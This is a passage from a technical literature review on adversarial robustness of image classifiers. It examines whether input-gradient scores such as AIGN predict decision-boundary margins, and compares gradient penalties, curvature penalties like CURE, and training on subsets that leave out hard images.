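The exponential factor depends only on the score gap F, and the three scores differ only in how much weight they give to the score gradient. The distance to the boundary is F / ‖∇F‖. If score gradients are similar across images, all three scores rank the images correctly, and the loss takes the least computation because it needs no input gradient. Measuring what the gradient adds would require comparing how well AIGN and the cumulative loss predict successful attacks. Ramesh and colleagues instead compare their method with other ways of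 choosing training subsets.

Other researchers started from distance itself. Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, ranked images by the smallest perturbation that a strong attack needed to change the label. They expected images that represent their class well to need larger perturbations. They compared this ranking with four others, based on:

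- how little the network's output changes after further training on different data
- how well an ensemble of networks agrees on the image
- how confident those networks are on average
- whether a network can still learn the image when training adds noise to protect privacy

The five rankings were strongly correlated overall on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also largely matched the choices of 400 people who picked the best or worst example from small sets of images. This supports the idea that typical images tend to be farther from the boundary.

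But Carlini and colleagues also tried and rejected two scores that resemble the components of AIGN. One was the size of the loss gradient in a trained network, which varied significantly from network to network. (They do not specify whether this was the input gradient or the weight gradient.) The other was the order in which a network learns its training examples, which changed with the architecture. Averaging over epochs may reduce the variation in gradient size between networks, but it makes AIGN depend more on the order of learning.

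Ramesh and colleagues nevertheless treat the ranking as a stable property of the data set, citing Garg and Roy, and compare AIGN values from two different architectures on CIFAR-10. Architecture can change how fast a network learns hard images. Doan and colleagues trained the small network LeNet with and without batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using their mean and spread within each batch. The loss on mislabelled images fell towards zero much faster with batch normalisation. This should lower the AIGN of those images, although they might still rank as the hardest.

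Carlini and colleagues also found images that contradict the claim. Networks learn the digit 1 in MNIST easily and classify it with very high confidence, but small perturbations are enough to change the label. These images resemble input C in the earlier table, which had a large score gap that fell steeply. Networks were also highly confident about some unusual shirts in Fashion-MNIST that lay near the boundary, apparently because they had memorised the shirts. AIGN would probably rate the digits as easy, because the network learns them early, but it might rate the shirts as hard if the network learned them late.

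### Attack success in order of AIGN

The most direct evidence for the claim is an experiment in which Ramesh and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10 images by AIGN and attacked them in that order. They used twenty steps of PGD at epsilon = 8/2550, a tenth of the usual size, against ResNet-18 networks with ordinary training. Adversarial accuracy fell roughly linearly from the easiest training images to the hardest, and it also fell on the test images. The pattern appeared in a network trained on all the data and in networks trained on 60% of it.

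This is good evidence of a real association, but the linear decline shows that the ranking is far from perfect. If AIGN ranked images exactly by margin, nearly all images up to some point in the order would survive and nearly all after it would fail. Instead, survivors and failures overlap across much of the order. Even if accuracy fell in a straight line from 100% to 0%, a random survivor would have a lower AIGN than a random failure only 83% of the time, and a shallower line would give a lower figure.

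Part of the decline on the test images is probably unrelated to margins. An image that the network already misclassifies counts as a failure under attack, however far it is from the boundary. AIGN uses the correct label, so such images tend to have high values. In the same paper, a network trained on a random 60% of CIFAR-10 misclassified 6.7% of clean test images. If all of these were in the hardest tenth, adversarial accuracy there could not exceed 33%, even if the attack changed no predictions. The training images are a better test for the network trained on all the data, because it should classify nearly all of them correctly.

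At 8/255, PGD typically reduces an ordinary network's accuracy to about zero, which leaves almost no surviving images to compare. At the smaller epsilon of 8/2550, the network trained on a random 60% still classified 49.5% of test images correctly. That is about 53% of the images it got right without an attack, so the attack divides those images into two groups of similar size. It shows only whether PGD could find an adversarial example within that one radius, not how far any image is from the boundary.

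A small epsilon also favours a gradient-based score, because the first-order estimate of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues is most accurate at short distances. Over a distance ten times as long, the gradient can change more, so the ranking may not hold. The earlier warning about saturation and PGD on the cross-entropy loss also applies here.

The adversarial examples at this radius may also depend heavily on the particular network. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) attacked a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 and ran each successful adversarial example through four more networks, trained the same way from different random starting weights. When epsilon was small, many of the examples hardly changed the average output of the other four. Crawford and colleagues call these examples adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of one trained network. At larger epsilon,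 most examples also affected the other networks, which suggests that the attack had changed features that networks commonly use to recognise the classes.

The results of Crawford and colleagues start at 1/255, which is slightly larger than 8/2550, so many of the successful attacks on hard images may have exploited blind spots of a single network. The ranking could still be right, because an image can be close to the boundary in every network but in a different direction in each. It is therefore important to check whether an AIGN computed on one network predicts which images are vulnerable in another.

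Ramesh and colleagues also support the claim with plots of the network's features, which are the numbers that enter its last layer. They reduced these features to two dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. The 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest AIGN formed the cores of the class clusters, while the 10,000 with the highest AIGN lay at the edges and mixed with other classes.

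These are not distances in input space, and UMAP doesn't even preserve distances between features. The pictures do suggest that easy images have large score gaps. The last layer is linear, so in feature space the distance to the boundary between two classes is the score gap divided by a constant for that pair. But an image in the middle of a cluster can be close to the boundary in input space if a small change in its pixels changes its features a lot.

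The separation was less clear in a network trained for robustness with TRADES. Ramesh and colleagues found that 12 principal components captured 95% of the variance in the ordinary network's 512 features, while the TRADES network needed 143. A two-dimensional picture therefore leaves out much more of the TRADES network's feature space.

### Measured margins of individual images

Studies that estimate margins directly mostly agree that hard images are closer to the boundary, but they also show that margins and gradients can shrink together. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* used DeepFool to estimate the average margin of 1,000 randomly chosen images during training. In a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, this average rose after the first epoch and then declined over the next 39, while accuracy improved. Training and test images had nearly the same margins.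 Adversarial training greatly reduced the decline.

Loss gradients usually shrink over the same period, as the network fits more images. Gomes found that the average norm on CIFAR-10 test images was almost three quarters lower in networks trained for 100 epochs than in those trained for 20. If both trends hold in the same network, a typical image's gradient gets smaller as the boundary gets closer, the opposite of what we would expect from the claim. A fall in an image's gradient during training is therefore not evidence that its margin is growing, though ranking images by gradient at a single moment could still be valid.

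The same study's comparisons of images within a network support the claim. Misclassified images, which tend to have large loss gradients, were much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones under both ordinary and adversarial training. A distant boundary was evidently not typical for misclassified images in these networks, although it is possible, as the earlier example with F = −8 showed.

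The proposed explanation also suggests why AIGN might be related to the margin. Cross-entropy penalises mistakes, so training pushes the boundary towards misclassified images until it passes them. A newly learned image is therefore close to the boundary. If the boundary does not move much further, images learned late will have small margins when training ends. This remains a hypothesis, because the study did not track the margins of individual images after the boundary passed them.

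Theunissen, Mouton and Davel (2023), in *The Missing Margin*, created hard images deliberately. In some training sets, they gave random wrong labels to 20% of the MNIST images or 10% of the CIFAR-10 images. In others, they replaced the same share of images with random noise but kept the labels. They trained networks of increasing size until each network fitted almost all the data. For 10,000 correctly classified training images per network, they then used an optimiser to search for the nearest boundary point with each of the nine other classes.

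The mislabelled images and the noise images both had much smaller margins than the clean images in the same networks. Wrong labels also greatly reduced the margins of the clean images, while noise images had little effect on them, especially in large networks.

Mislabelled images probably have small margins because they often lie near correctly labelled images of another class, and the boundary has to pass between them. This can't explain the small margins of the noise images, which on MNIST were extremely far from every other image. Theunissen and colleagues speculate that training does little to push the boundary away from such isolated points once the network has fitted them.

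Both kinds of image should also have a high AIGN. The MNIST networks needed 1,000 epochs to fit the wrong labels, compared with 100 for the other training sets, and earlier work found that networks learn noise images later than clean ones. The results therefore fit the claim, but Theunissen and colleagues did not measure gradients. The hard images they used are also extreme, so the relationship may be weaker among ordinary photographs.

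A simpler predictor of the margin is the distance to the nearest training image with a different label. If the network classifies both images correctly, the margin can't be larger than this distance. Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, tested this predictor on the largest networks trained with wrong labels. The distance explained only 17% of the variation in margins on MNIST and 11% on CIFAR-10, and most margins were much smaller than the distance. The relationship was clearest for MNIST images with a differently labelled neighbour less than 2 units away.

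Mouton suspects that pixel distance measures visual similarity poorly, particularly for photographs with varied backgrounds. Whatever the reason, most of the variation in margins between images remains unexplained, and AIGN could account for some of it. AIGN would have the advantage of depending on both what the network has learned and where the images lie.

### Ranking images by score gap

The score gap is a stronger competitor to AIGN, at least in robust networks. For the comparison described earlier, Ngnawé and colleagues used FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, to estimate the l-infinity margins of all 10,000 test images in each of 32 robust networks. To check these estimates, they compared each network's accuracy under AutoAttack with the share of images that it classified correctly and that had an estimated margin above 8/255. The two differed by an average of 1.3 percentage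 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100.

They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Without ties, a τ of 0.75 means that the rankings agree on 87.5% of pairs of images. For 30 of the networks, τ was between 0.68 and 0.85, so the score gap put 84–92% of pairs in the right order. For the two exceptions, τ was 0.28 and 0.43, so the score gap ordered 64% and about 72% of pairs correctly.

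Ngnawé and colleagues also prove that a network is perfectly margin-consistent exactly when, for every epsilon, some threshold on the score gap separates all vulnerable images from all safe ones. In the 30 consistent networks, at epsilon = 8/255, a randomly chosen vulnerable image had a smaller score gap than a randomly chosen safe one in 93–98% of cases. The highest possible figure for AIGN with a linear decline in accuracy was 83%. These figures come from different kinds of network and different values of epsilon, so they do not show that the score gap would also do better than AIGN in an ordinary network.

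Detecting nearly all vulnerable images is harder. An image is flagged when its score gap falls below a threshold. A threshold high enough to miss only 5% of the vulnerable images also flagged 12–33% of the safe ones in the 30 networks. In the two exceptions, it flagged more than 80% of the safe images, so the score gap is almost useless there for this purpose. How well the score gap ranked images did not depend on the network's overall robustness. One of the exceptions had 63.9% adversarial accuracy, among the highest in the comparison.

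For the two exceptions, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network to predict the margin from an image's features, using 5,000 training images whose margins had already been estimated. This raised τ from 0.28 to 0.57 for one and from 0.43 to 0.62 for the other, so the features contained information about the margin that the score gap did not.

They suggest that the score gap works when the part of the network that computes the features stretches distances by about the same factor at every image, at least in directions toward the boundary. This is close to the earlier premise that score gradients must be similar in size across images. When this condition holds, the loss gradient should also rank images fairly well, because it shrinks as the score gap grows. But one could then use the score gap directly and avoid computing these gradients in every epoch of training.

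It is unclear whether this applies to ordinarily trained networks, which Ramesh and colleagues used to test AIGN at the small epsilon. Ngnawé and colleagues left out networks with zero adversarial accuracy, arguing that margins may not be meaningful when every image is vulnerable. They also warn that very long training could weaken the relationship between score gaps and margins. Such training tends to draw the features of each class towards a single point, so the score gaps within a class would become nearly equal even if the margins still differed.

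### Comparing gradients with margins directly

None of these studies reported how well gradient norms and margins correlate across the same images. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* comes closest. It reports vanishing gradients, but they were observed while measuring the boundary's size, not while testing whether gradients measure distance to the boundary. The gradients vanished mainly at points that weren't chosen for being near the training data, so these points may not have resembled real images.

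The observation may also be partly circular, because the study locates the boundary with FGSM, which leaves an input unchanged if its gradient is exactly zero. Such an input would appear to have no boundary nearby even if it had one. The study recommends a different attack for regions where the gradient vanishes.

A direct comparison would need a reliable way to measure margins. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) shows why DeepFool can miss the smallest perturbation. Mouton modified the algorithm to take shorter steps and turn back after crossing the boundary. On ten networks, this version found smaller average distances than the slower optimiser he used with Theunissen and Davel. Measurement errors matter more when comparing individual images than when comparing averages, because an error that is larger for some images than for others can change their order.

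The comparison should include only correctly classified images and use an attack that works on the scores, so that neither existing mistakes nor saturation can produce the result. It should also test how well AIGN predicts the margin compared with the cumulative loss, the score gap and the linearised distance. If AIGN no longer correlated with the margin among images with similar score gaps, it would add no information about the margin beyond the score gap.

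## Changing the training: gradient penalties, curvature penalties and leaving out hard samples

If small gradients make images hard to attack, training a network to have smaller gradients should make it more robust. Such an experiment gives better evidence about cause than a correlation does, because the researcher chooses what to change. But a change in training usually affects more than one quantity. A gradient penalty may also lower curvature, and removing hard images also changes the mix of classes.

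### Penalising the input gradient

Gradient penalties are older than the study of adversarial examples. Drucker and LeCun described one in 1992 as a way to help networks generalise. They called it double backpropagation because training goes backwards through the network twice, first to compute the input gradient and then to find how its size depends on the weights. Ross and Doshi-Velez applied the idea to adversarial robustness in 2017. A year later, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues judged that such penalties either had produced little robustness on complex data sets or had not been thoroughly tested.

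Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, obtained much better results on ImageNet. They used a Swin Transformer, an image classifier built from attention layers, and minimised

0.8 × loss + 1.2 × epsilon × ‖loss gradient‖₁

with epsilon = 4/255, converted to the scale on which the network receives its pixel values. Epsilon times the l1 norm is the first-order estimate of how much an l-infinity attack can raise the loss. The penalty therefore approximates adversarial training, but training never has to compute an attack.

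The table gives accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

The penalty reaches about 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training at 4/255, and each training step takes 63% as much computation. The gap between the two methods grows from 0.4 percentage points at the smallest radius to 4.5 at the largest, as expected, because the first-order estimate gets less accurate with distance. However, adversarial training used perturbations of 4/255, and training with smaller ones might have given better results at the smaller radii. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a small ResNet reached 39.6% robust accuracy with the penalty and 42.1% with adversarial training.

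Most of the gain in robustness appears to be real, although a network could in principle satisfy the penalty just by becoming more confident, which also shrinks the loss gradient, as the rescaling examples showed. Higher confidence alone would probably not protect a network against AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free attack and a loss that cancels the scale of the scores. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks lowered accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points, and accuracy fell smoothly to zero as epsilon grew.

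### Why the penalty needs smooth activations

The gradient penalty works only with some activation functions. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with ReLU and versions that replaced ReLU with GELU or SiLU, which are smooth functions of a similar shape. They trained each version once with the gradient penalty and once with adversarial training. With the penalty, the GELU and SiLU networks reached 30.0% and 30.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, while the ReLU network reached only 6.8%. With adversarial training, all three reached between 31.6% and 33.4%.

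In a ReLU network, the input gradient of each score is constant within a linear piece and jumps at the kinks between pieces. A small change in the weights can move a kink past an image and abruptly change the gradient there, but the derivative of the penalty doesn't include this effect. A weight update that should shrink the gradient may therefore fail to do so. The ReLU network's clean accuracy also collapsed, to 16.9%, so the optimisation failed, and the result doesn't show that a ReLU network with small gradients would be easy to attack.

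Curvature also helps explain why penalizing the gradient at one point can protect a whole ball around it. A small gradient at the image is useful only if the gradient doesn't grow quickly nearby. The penalty doesn't require this directly, but the Swin Transformer's curvature fell along with its gradient. Compared with ordinary training, the penalty reduced the average l2 norm of the loss gradient from 28.7 to 0.31, and the average largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian, a measure of curvature, from roughly a million to 0.79.

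The adversarially trained network had nearly the same values, 0.31 and 0.75, but its adversarial accuracy was 4.5 percentage points higher. To find out why, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved 1,000 images step by step towards adversarial examples. The gradient and the curvature both rose faster in the network trained with the penalty. Two networks with almost identical gradients and curvatures at the clean images can therefore differ in how well they resist attack if these quantities change differently across the ball.

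### Gradients of images that survive an attack

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also compared images within single networks, which is directly relevant to the claim about easy samples. They attacked 10,000 ImageNet images with ten steps of PGD and averaged the l1 norm of the loss gradient separately for images that survived the attack and images that did not. In an adversarially trained Swin Transformer, the average was 11 for the survivors and 76 for the rest.

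Some of this difference comes from images that the network misclassified without any attack. These were 23.1% of the images and more than half of the 40.8% that count as failures. Most of them had large gradients, so the comparison doesn't show how much gradients differ between the vulnerable and safe images that the network classified correctly before an attack.

The problem with PGD is clearer in the results for an ordinary ResNet-50. Only 0.25% of images, about 25, survived PGD, and their average gradient norm was 0.03, compared with 3,021 for the rest. But AutoAttack reduced the same network's accuracy to zero. The images with tiny gradients were probably ones on which PGD had failed, rather than ones far from the boundary.

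Penalising gradients can also make them less useful as a sign of misclassification. Misclassified images nearly always had large gradients in the adversarially trained Swin Transformer, but many more of them had small gradients in the network trained with the penalty.

The direction of the gradient can matter as well as its size. In another experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the gradients of the class scores to line up with the edges in each image, without penalizing their norm. The resulting model had 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. Training might still have changed the size of the gradients indirectly, but the result shows that changing gradients can improve robustness without a penalty on their size.

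### The CURE penalty step by step

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed their curvature penalty, CURE, to test whether lower curvature causes the robustness of adversarially trained networks or is only a by-product.

Their starting point is the Hessian H of the loss ℓ with respect to the input. They want all its eigenvalues to be small, whether positive or negative, so they penalise the sum of the squared eigenvalues. Computing all 3,072 eigenvalues for every CIFAR-10 image would take far too long, but the sum has a simpler form:

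sum of squared eigenvalues = average of ‖Hz‖²

The average is over random directions z whose entries follow a standard normal distribution. The product Hz measures how the gradient changes along z, so two gradients are enough to estimate it:

Hz ≈ [∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)] / h

Here h sets the distance over which the penalty controls the gradient. A finite h also makes the penalty sensitive to kinks in a ReLU network that lie between the two points.

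Averaging over many random directions would still be slow, and most directions have almost no curvature. CURE therefore uses a single direction that tends to have high curvature, the one in which FGSM moves the image:

z = sign(∇ℓ(x)) / ‖sign(∇ℓ(x))‖

The final penalty is

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

Training adds a multiple of this penalty to the ordinary loss. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned ordinarily trained networks for 20 epochs, raising h gradually during the first five. Although the penalty acts along only one direction per image, the estimated curvature over all directions also fell.

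When the loss is a straight line, CURE adds no penalty, however steep the line is, while a gradient penalty still pushes the slope down. CURE also differs from FGSM training, which trains the network to classify the perturbed image correctly. CURE only penalizes the difference between the gradient at the perturbed image and the gradient at the original.

The results on CIFAR-10 under twenty steps of PGD at epsilon = 8/255 were:

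| Network and test | Ordinary | CURE | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, PGD | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, PGD | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE recovers most of the robustness of adversarial training. This robustness did not seem to come from gradient masking, because increasing PGD to 100 steps lowered the WideResNet's accuracy only to 41.1%, and its accuracy under the gradient-free attack SPSA was 44.5%. On SVHN, CURE raised accuracy under ten-step PGD with epsilon = 12/255 from 0.9% to 28.4%, compared with 33% for adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained networks are robust because their curvature drops. They suggest that higher-order effects or poorly chosen settings might explain the remaining gap between CURE and adversarial training.

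### Separating gradient from curvature

CURE also changes the gradient, which weakens this conclusion. One way for a network to reduce the penalty is to make its scores flatter, because that lowers the curvature of the log loss. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) measured both gradient norm and curvature in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100, and found that CURE lowered the average gradient norm exactly as much as a gradient penalty did.

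"Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks" measures normalised curvature, the size of the Hessian divided by the size of the gradient. Multiplying the loss by a constant multiplies both by the same amount, so the ratio stays the same. The paper's training method lowers curvature everywhere in input space, not just at the training images. It uses a smooth activation function whose sharpness is a trainable number, penalises that number, and limits how far each layer can stretch distances.

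The results come close to an experiment that varies gradient and curvature separately. The last two columns give accuracy under PGD at two l2 distances.

| Training | Gradient norm | Normalised curvature | l2 = 0.1 | l2 = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 271 | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| Low curvature | 22.0 | 70 | 39.7% | 17.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 61.1% | 38.1% |
| Low curvature and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 63.4% | 42.7% |
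| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 61.3% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial | 8.0 | 64 | 64.7% | 45.0% |

Reducing curvature to a quarter of its original value without shrinking the gradient raised robustness by less than two percentage points at l2 = 0.2. The gradient penalty raised robustness by 22 points, but it also lowered curvature by two thirds. CURE lowered normalised curvature less than the gradient penalty did, yet gave almost the same robustness. Part of CURE's success in 2018 may have come from smaller gradients.

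Curvature still mattered once the gradient was small. Adding the low-curvature method to the gradient penalty improved accuracy under attack by 0.8 percentage points at l2 = 0.05, by 2.3 at 0.1 and by 4.6 at 0.2. This fits the earlier bounds, in which curvature becomes more important with distance. Curvature could matter even more at larger distances, and l2 = 0.2 is less than half the common epsilon of 0.5. All six networks had clean accuracies between 76% and 78%, so differences in errors on clean inputs don't explain the results.

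Srinivas and colleagues also found that gradient norms were more than ten times larger on test images than on training images, while normalised curvature was nearly the same on both. This is another reason to be cautious about AIGN, which uses only training images.

### Curvature penalties after CURE

CURE did less well in a later comparison. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) introduced a penalty on departures of the loss from a straight line near each image. On CIFAR-10 under DeepFool, CURE reached 58.7% accuracy, compared with 64.3% for adversarial training and 65.9% for the new penalty. DeepFool is a fairly weak attack. Under the strongest attack in the comparison, the new penalty and TRADES gave the best results. On ImageNet at 4/255, the new penalty reached 47% under a PGD-style attack, using two PGD steps per image during training instead of 30, while adversarial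 training reached 39.7%.

This method is more like adversarial training than CURE is, because it uses perturbed images to find where the loss is least linear. CURE needs fewer gradient computations than adversarial training against a strong attack, but Srinivas and colleagues found that it took about as long as adversarial training with three PGD steps, at about 500 seconds per epoch. The gradient penalty took about 270 seconds and the low-curvature network 160.

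Later work has often tried to control curvature through the network's design. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026) varied how sharply the activation function bends and trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three forms of adversarial training. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was highest when the activation function's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, compared with 0.5 for the standard SiLU function.

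Yu and colleagues argue that activations with too little curvature limit what the network can learn, while too much curvature makes the loss sharper with respect to the weights. They did not measure input curvature, and they trained each setting only once. Still, their results are a reason not to assume that the smoothest possible network is the most robust. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) also favours controlling input curvature indirectly, because of the computation that explicit penalties require. However, it aims to stabilise explanations of a network's decisions, not to improve the network's accuracy under attack.

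### EasyCore: training on low-gradient images

EasyCore removes the training images with the largest gradients instead of adding a penalty to the loss. Ramesh and colleagues train one network on all the data and save a copy after each epoch. They use the copies to compute every training image's AIGN, sort the images by it, and train a new network on a chosen fraction with the lowest values. On ImageNet, they select the same number of images from each class because some classes are much easier than others.

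The selection happens only once, but the first training run takes extra time, so the method saves time only if people reuse the ranking often enough.

A two-dimensional example from Ramesh and colleagues shows why removing hard points might help. The 1,200 points form six round clusters from two classes. Two neighbouring clusters of opposite classes have centres 6 units apart and a standard deviation of 2.3 in each direction, so about 10% of each cluster's points lie closer to the other's centre. A network with 1.3 million parameters can fit these stray points by bending the boundary around them. When Ramesh and colleagues trained on only the 720 easiest points, the boundary looked simpler.

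They judged the boundary by eye and did not report its curvature or the margins. The result is unsurprising, because removing the stray points leaves a clearer gap between the classes. New points from the same clusters would still fall in that gap, some of them on the wrong side of any simple boundary. The example therefore shows that overlapping classes can complicate a boundary, but not that the simpler boundary resists attack better on new data.

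Ramesh and colleagues use real images to compare EasyCore with random subsets of the same size. The table gives results for ResNet-18 models trained in the ordinary way and attacked with twenty PGD steps at a small epsilon of 8/2550.

| Data set and share kept | Random, clean | EasyCore, clean | Random, PGD | EasyCore, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 58.73% | 57.95% | 44.63% | 46.66% |
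| CIFAR-10, 20% | 84.56% | 77.40% | 54.53% | 51.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 91.42% | 85.02% | 49.82% | 52.12% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 93.30% | 89.57% | 49.51% | 56.11% |
| CIFAR-100, 5% | 23.97% | 22.60% | 16.53% | 18.86% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 55.06% | 53.12% | 29.33% | 34.43% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 69.02% | 65.77% | 25.78% | 33.27% |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | 73.76% | 72.01% | 24.45% | 31.88% |

EasyCore has higher adversarial accuracy in seven of the eight comparisons but lower clean accuracy in all of them. At 20% of CIFAR-10, the loss of clean accuracy outweighs the gain in robustness. Of the images each network classified correctly, about 67% were still classified correctly under attack with EasyCore and 64% with the random subset. The difference is much larger at 60% of CIFAR-100, where the figures are 44% and 33%.

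More training data doesn't always improve robustness to PGD. With random subsets of CIFAR-10, accuracy under the attack fell from 54.53% to 49.51% as the share of data used for training rose from 20% to 60%. A fair comparison therefore needs subsets of equal size, which Ramesh and colleagues use. But their tables don't include a network trained on all the data, so they don't show whether removing hard images is better than keeping them.

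The TRADES results are a stronger test because both the training perturbations and the attack use epsilon = 8/255. The table shows accuracy under twenty steps of PGD.

| Share kept | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, EasyCore | CIFAR-100, random | CIFAR-100, EasyCore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23.83% | 28.41% | 7.04% | 11.94% |
| 20% | 36.27% | 38.71% | 14.05% | 19.90% |
| 40% | 42.46% | 44.50% | 19.15% | 23.52% |
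| 60% | 46.27% | 48.01% | 22.40% | 25.53% |

EasyCore does better in all of these comparisons, and it also improves clean accuracy except at 5% of CIFAR-10. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, however, it does better at 5% and 20% but worse at 40%, with 51.66% against 52.76% for a random subset.

The same table shows that harder images can still be useful. Increasing the share of the training set kept by EasyCore from 40% to 60% added the next-hardest fifth of the images and raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.5 percentage points. Under TRADES, these experiments did not reach a point where additional images became harmful, if one exists. Ramesh and colleagues didn't use AutoAttack, so some of the differences between methods could come from images on which PGD failed.

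### Removing the hardest fifth

Lee and colleagues include the missing comparison with the full data set. They ranked CIFAR-10 images by accumulated 0-1 loss, which counts how often the network misclassifies an image during training and doesn't use an input gradient. They trained a WideResNet with PGD at 8/255 and tested it with an adaptive version of AutoAttack.

| Training data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
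|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 images | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |

Removing hard images improved robustness by 1.6 percentage points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. Removing the same number of easy images reduced robustness, so the gain didn't come merely from having less data. When Lee and colleagues varied the number of images removed, robustness improved until about 20% were removed and then declined.

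In that experiment, Lee and colleagues trained on all the data for the first 90 of 110 epochs and removed images only for the last 20, so the network had already learned something from the hard ones. EasyCore never trains on hard images and removes at least 40% of the data. The two studies use different networks and scores, but Lee and colleagues' results suggest that EasyCore may remove more data than is best for robustness.

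### Memorisation

Lee and colleagues attribute the harm to memorisation. They trained one network with the 5,000 hardest images and another without them, then attacked both networks on those images. The network that had trained on them reached up to 100% robust accuracy, while the other scored close to 0%. But a network could classify many of the 5,000 easiest images correctly under attack without having trained on them.

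The timing also fits this explanation. When the learning rate dropped at epoch 100 of a longer run, robust accuracy began to rise on the hard training images and fell on the test images. Accuracy on the easy training images hardly changed. In another experiment, ordinary training on only the 10,000 hardest images gave 77.60% clean test accuracy, so these images contain useful information about their classes. Adversarial training on the same images gave only 19.92% clean accuracy, and its robust accuracy of 8.68% was below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

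Lee and colleagues use a two-class linear model to explain why memorising some images might damage performance on others. Normal examples have one robust feature, which an attack is too small to reverse. Hard examples lack that feature but have a memorisation feature, which looks robust in training but becomes vulnerable on new data. With m normal and n hard examples, adversarial training gives the two features weights in the ratio m to n, so adding hard examples shifts weight away from the robust feature.

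The theorem assumes that the model has a nonzero constant term. Normal examples have a value of zero for the memorisation feature, so its weight doesn't affect them directly. Reducing the weight of the robust feature changes their predicted labels only if there is a nonzero constant, which then counts for relatively more. But in Lee and colleagues' balanced and symmetric problem, the best constant is zero, so the number of hard examples makes no difference to accuracy on normal ones. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the memorisation account than the theorem is.

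The account also doesn't readily explain EasyCore's gains under ordinary training. Lee and colleagues found that removing hard images helped less when the perturbations used in training were smaller. At 2/255, removing the hardest 10% lowered robust accuracy slightly, from 83.04% to 82.70%. Ramesh and colleagues trained their ordinary networks without any perturbations, so something else may explain the improvement they found.

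### Other explanations

Part of EasyCore's benefit could come from leaving out a few mislabelled images, even if the other hard images were harmless. Mislabelled images usually have a high AIGN, and Theunissen and colleagues found that wrong labels greatly reduce the margins of correctly labelled images.

Lee and colleagues gave random labels to the 5,000 hardest images to test how much the original labels mattered. Robust accuracy at the end of adversarial training was 45.67%, compared with 46.07% with the original labels, so those labels contributed almost nothing to robustness. Removing the images raised robust accuracy to 48.81%. But the random labels lowered clean accuracy from 86.82% to 82.31%, which suggests that most of the original labels were correct. Label noise alone is therefore unlikely to explain why training on these images reduces robustness.

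Gradient masking is a less likely explanation for Lee and colleagues' gains than for Ramesh and colleagues'. When Lee and colleagues removed the hardest 10% of CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD fell slightly, from 56.44% to 56.18%, while accuracy under the stronger attack rose from 51.80% to 52.56%. Masking would normally inflate accuracy under PGD. Ramesh and colleagues' results for EasyCore rely on PGD alone, and training on easy images might make a network more confident and its loss gradients smaller. An attack on the score gap would show whether this affected the results.

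Lee and colleagues saw how misleading PGD can be when they used label smoothing on SVHN. Label smoothing replaces the training target of 100% for the correct class with a lower figure and divides the rest among the other classes. It raised accuracy under PGD from 52.88% to 66.20%, but accuracy under the stronger attack rose only from 35.20% to 38.44%.

Removing hard images also changes the balance of classes. In CIFAR-10, a disproportionate share of the hard images show birds, cats, deer, dogs or frogs. With TRADES, removing the hardest 10% overall raised robust accuracy from 54.08% to 54.64%, but removing the hardest 10% of each class raised it only to 54.22%, a quarter of the gain. These differences are small enough that chance could play a part, but three other difficulty scores gave the same pattern. Class balance can't explain everything, since EasyCore also improved PGD accuracy on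 the full ImageNet data set, where Ramesh and colleagues kept the classes balanced. With 40% of the data, PGD accuracy rose from 16.11% to 19.46% under a very small attack.

None of these experiments shows that a large input gradient makes a training image harmful. AIGN may work because it identifies images that networks learn late. Lee and colleagues' count of mistakes also identifies such images, without computing input gradients. A direct comparison would use each score to remove the same number of images, then test the resulting networks with the same strong attack.

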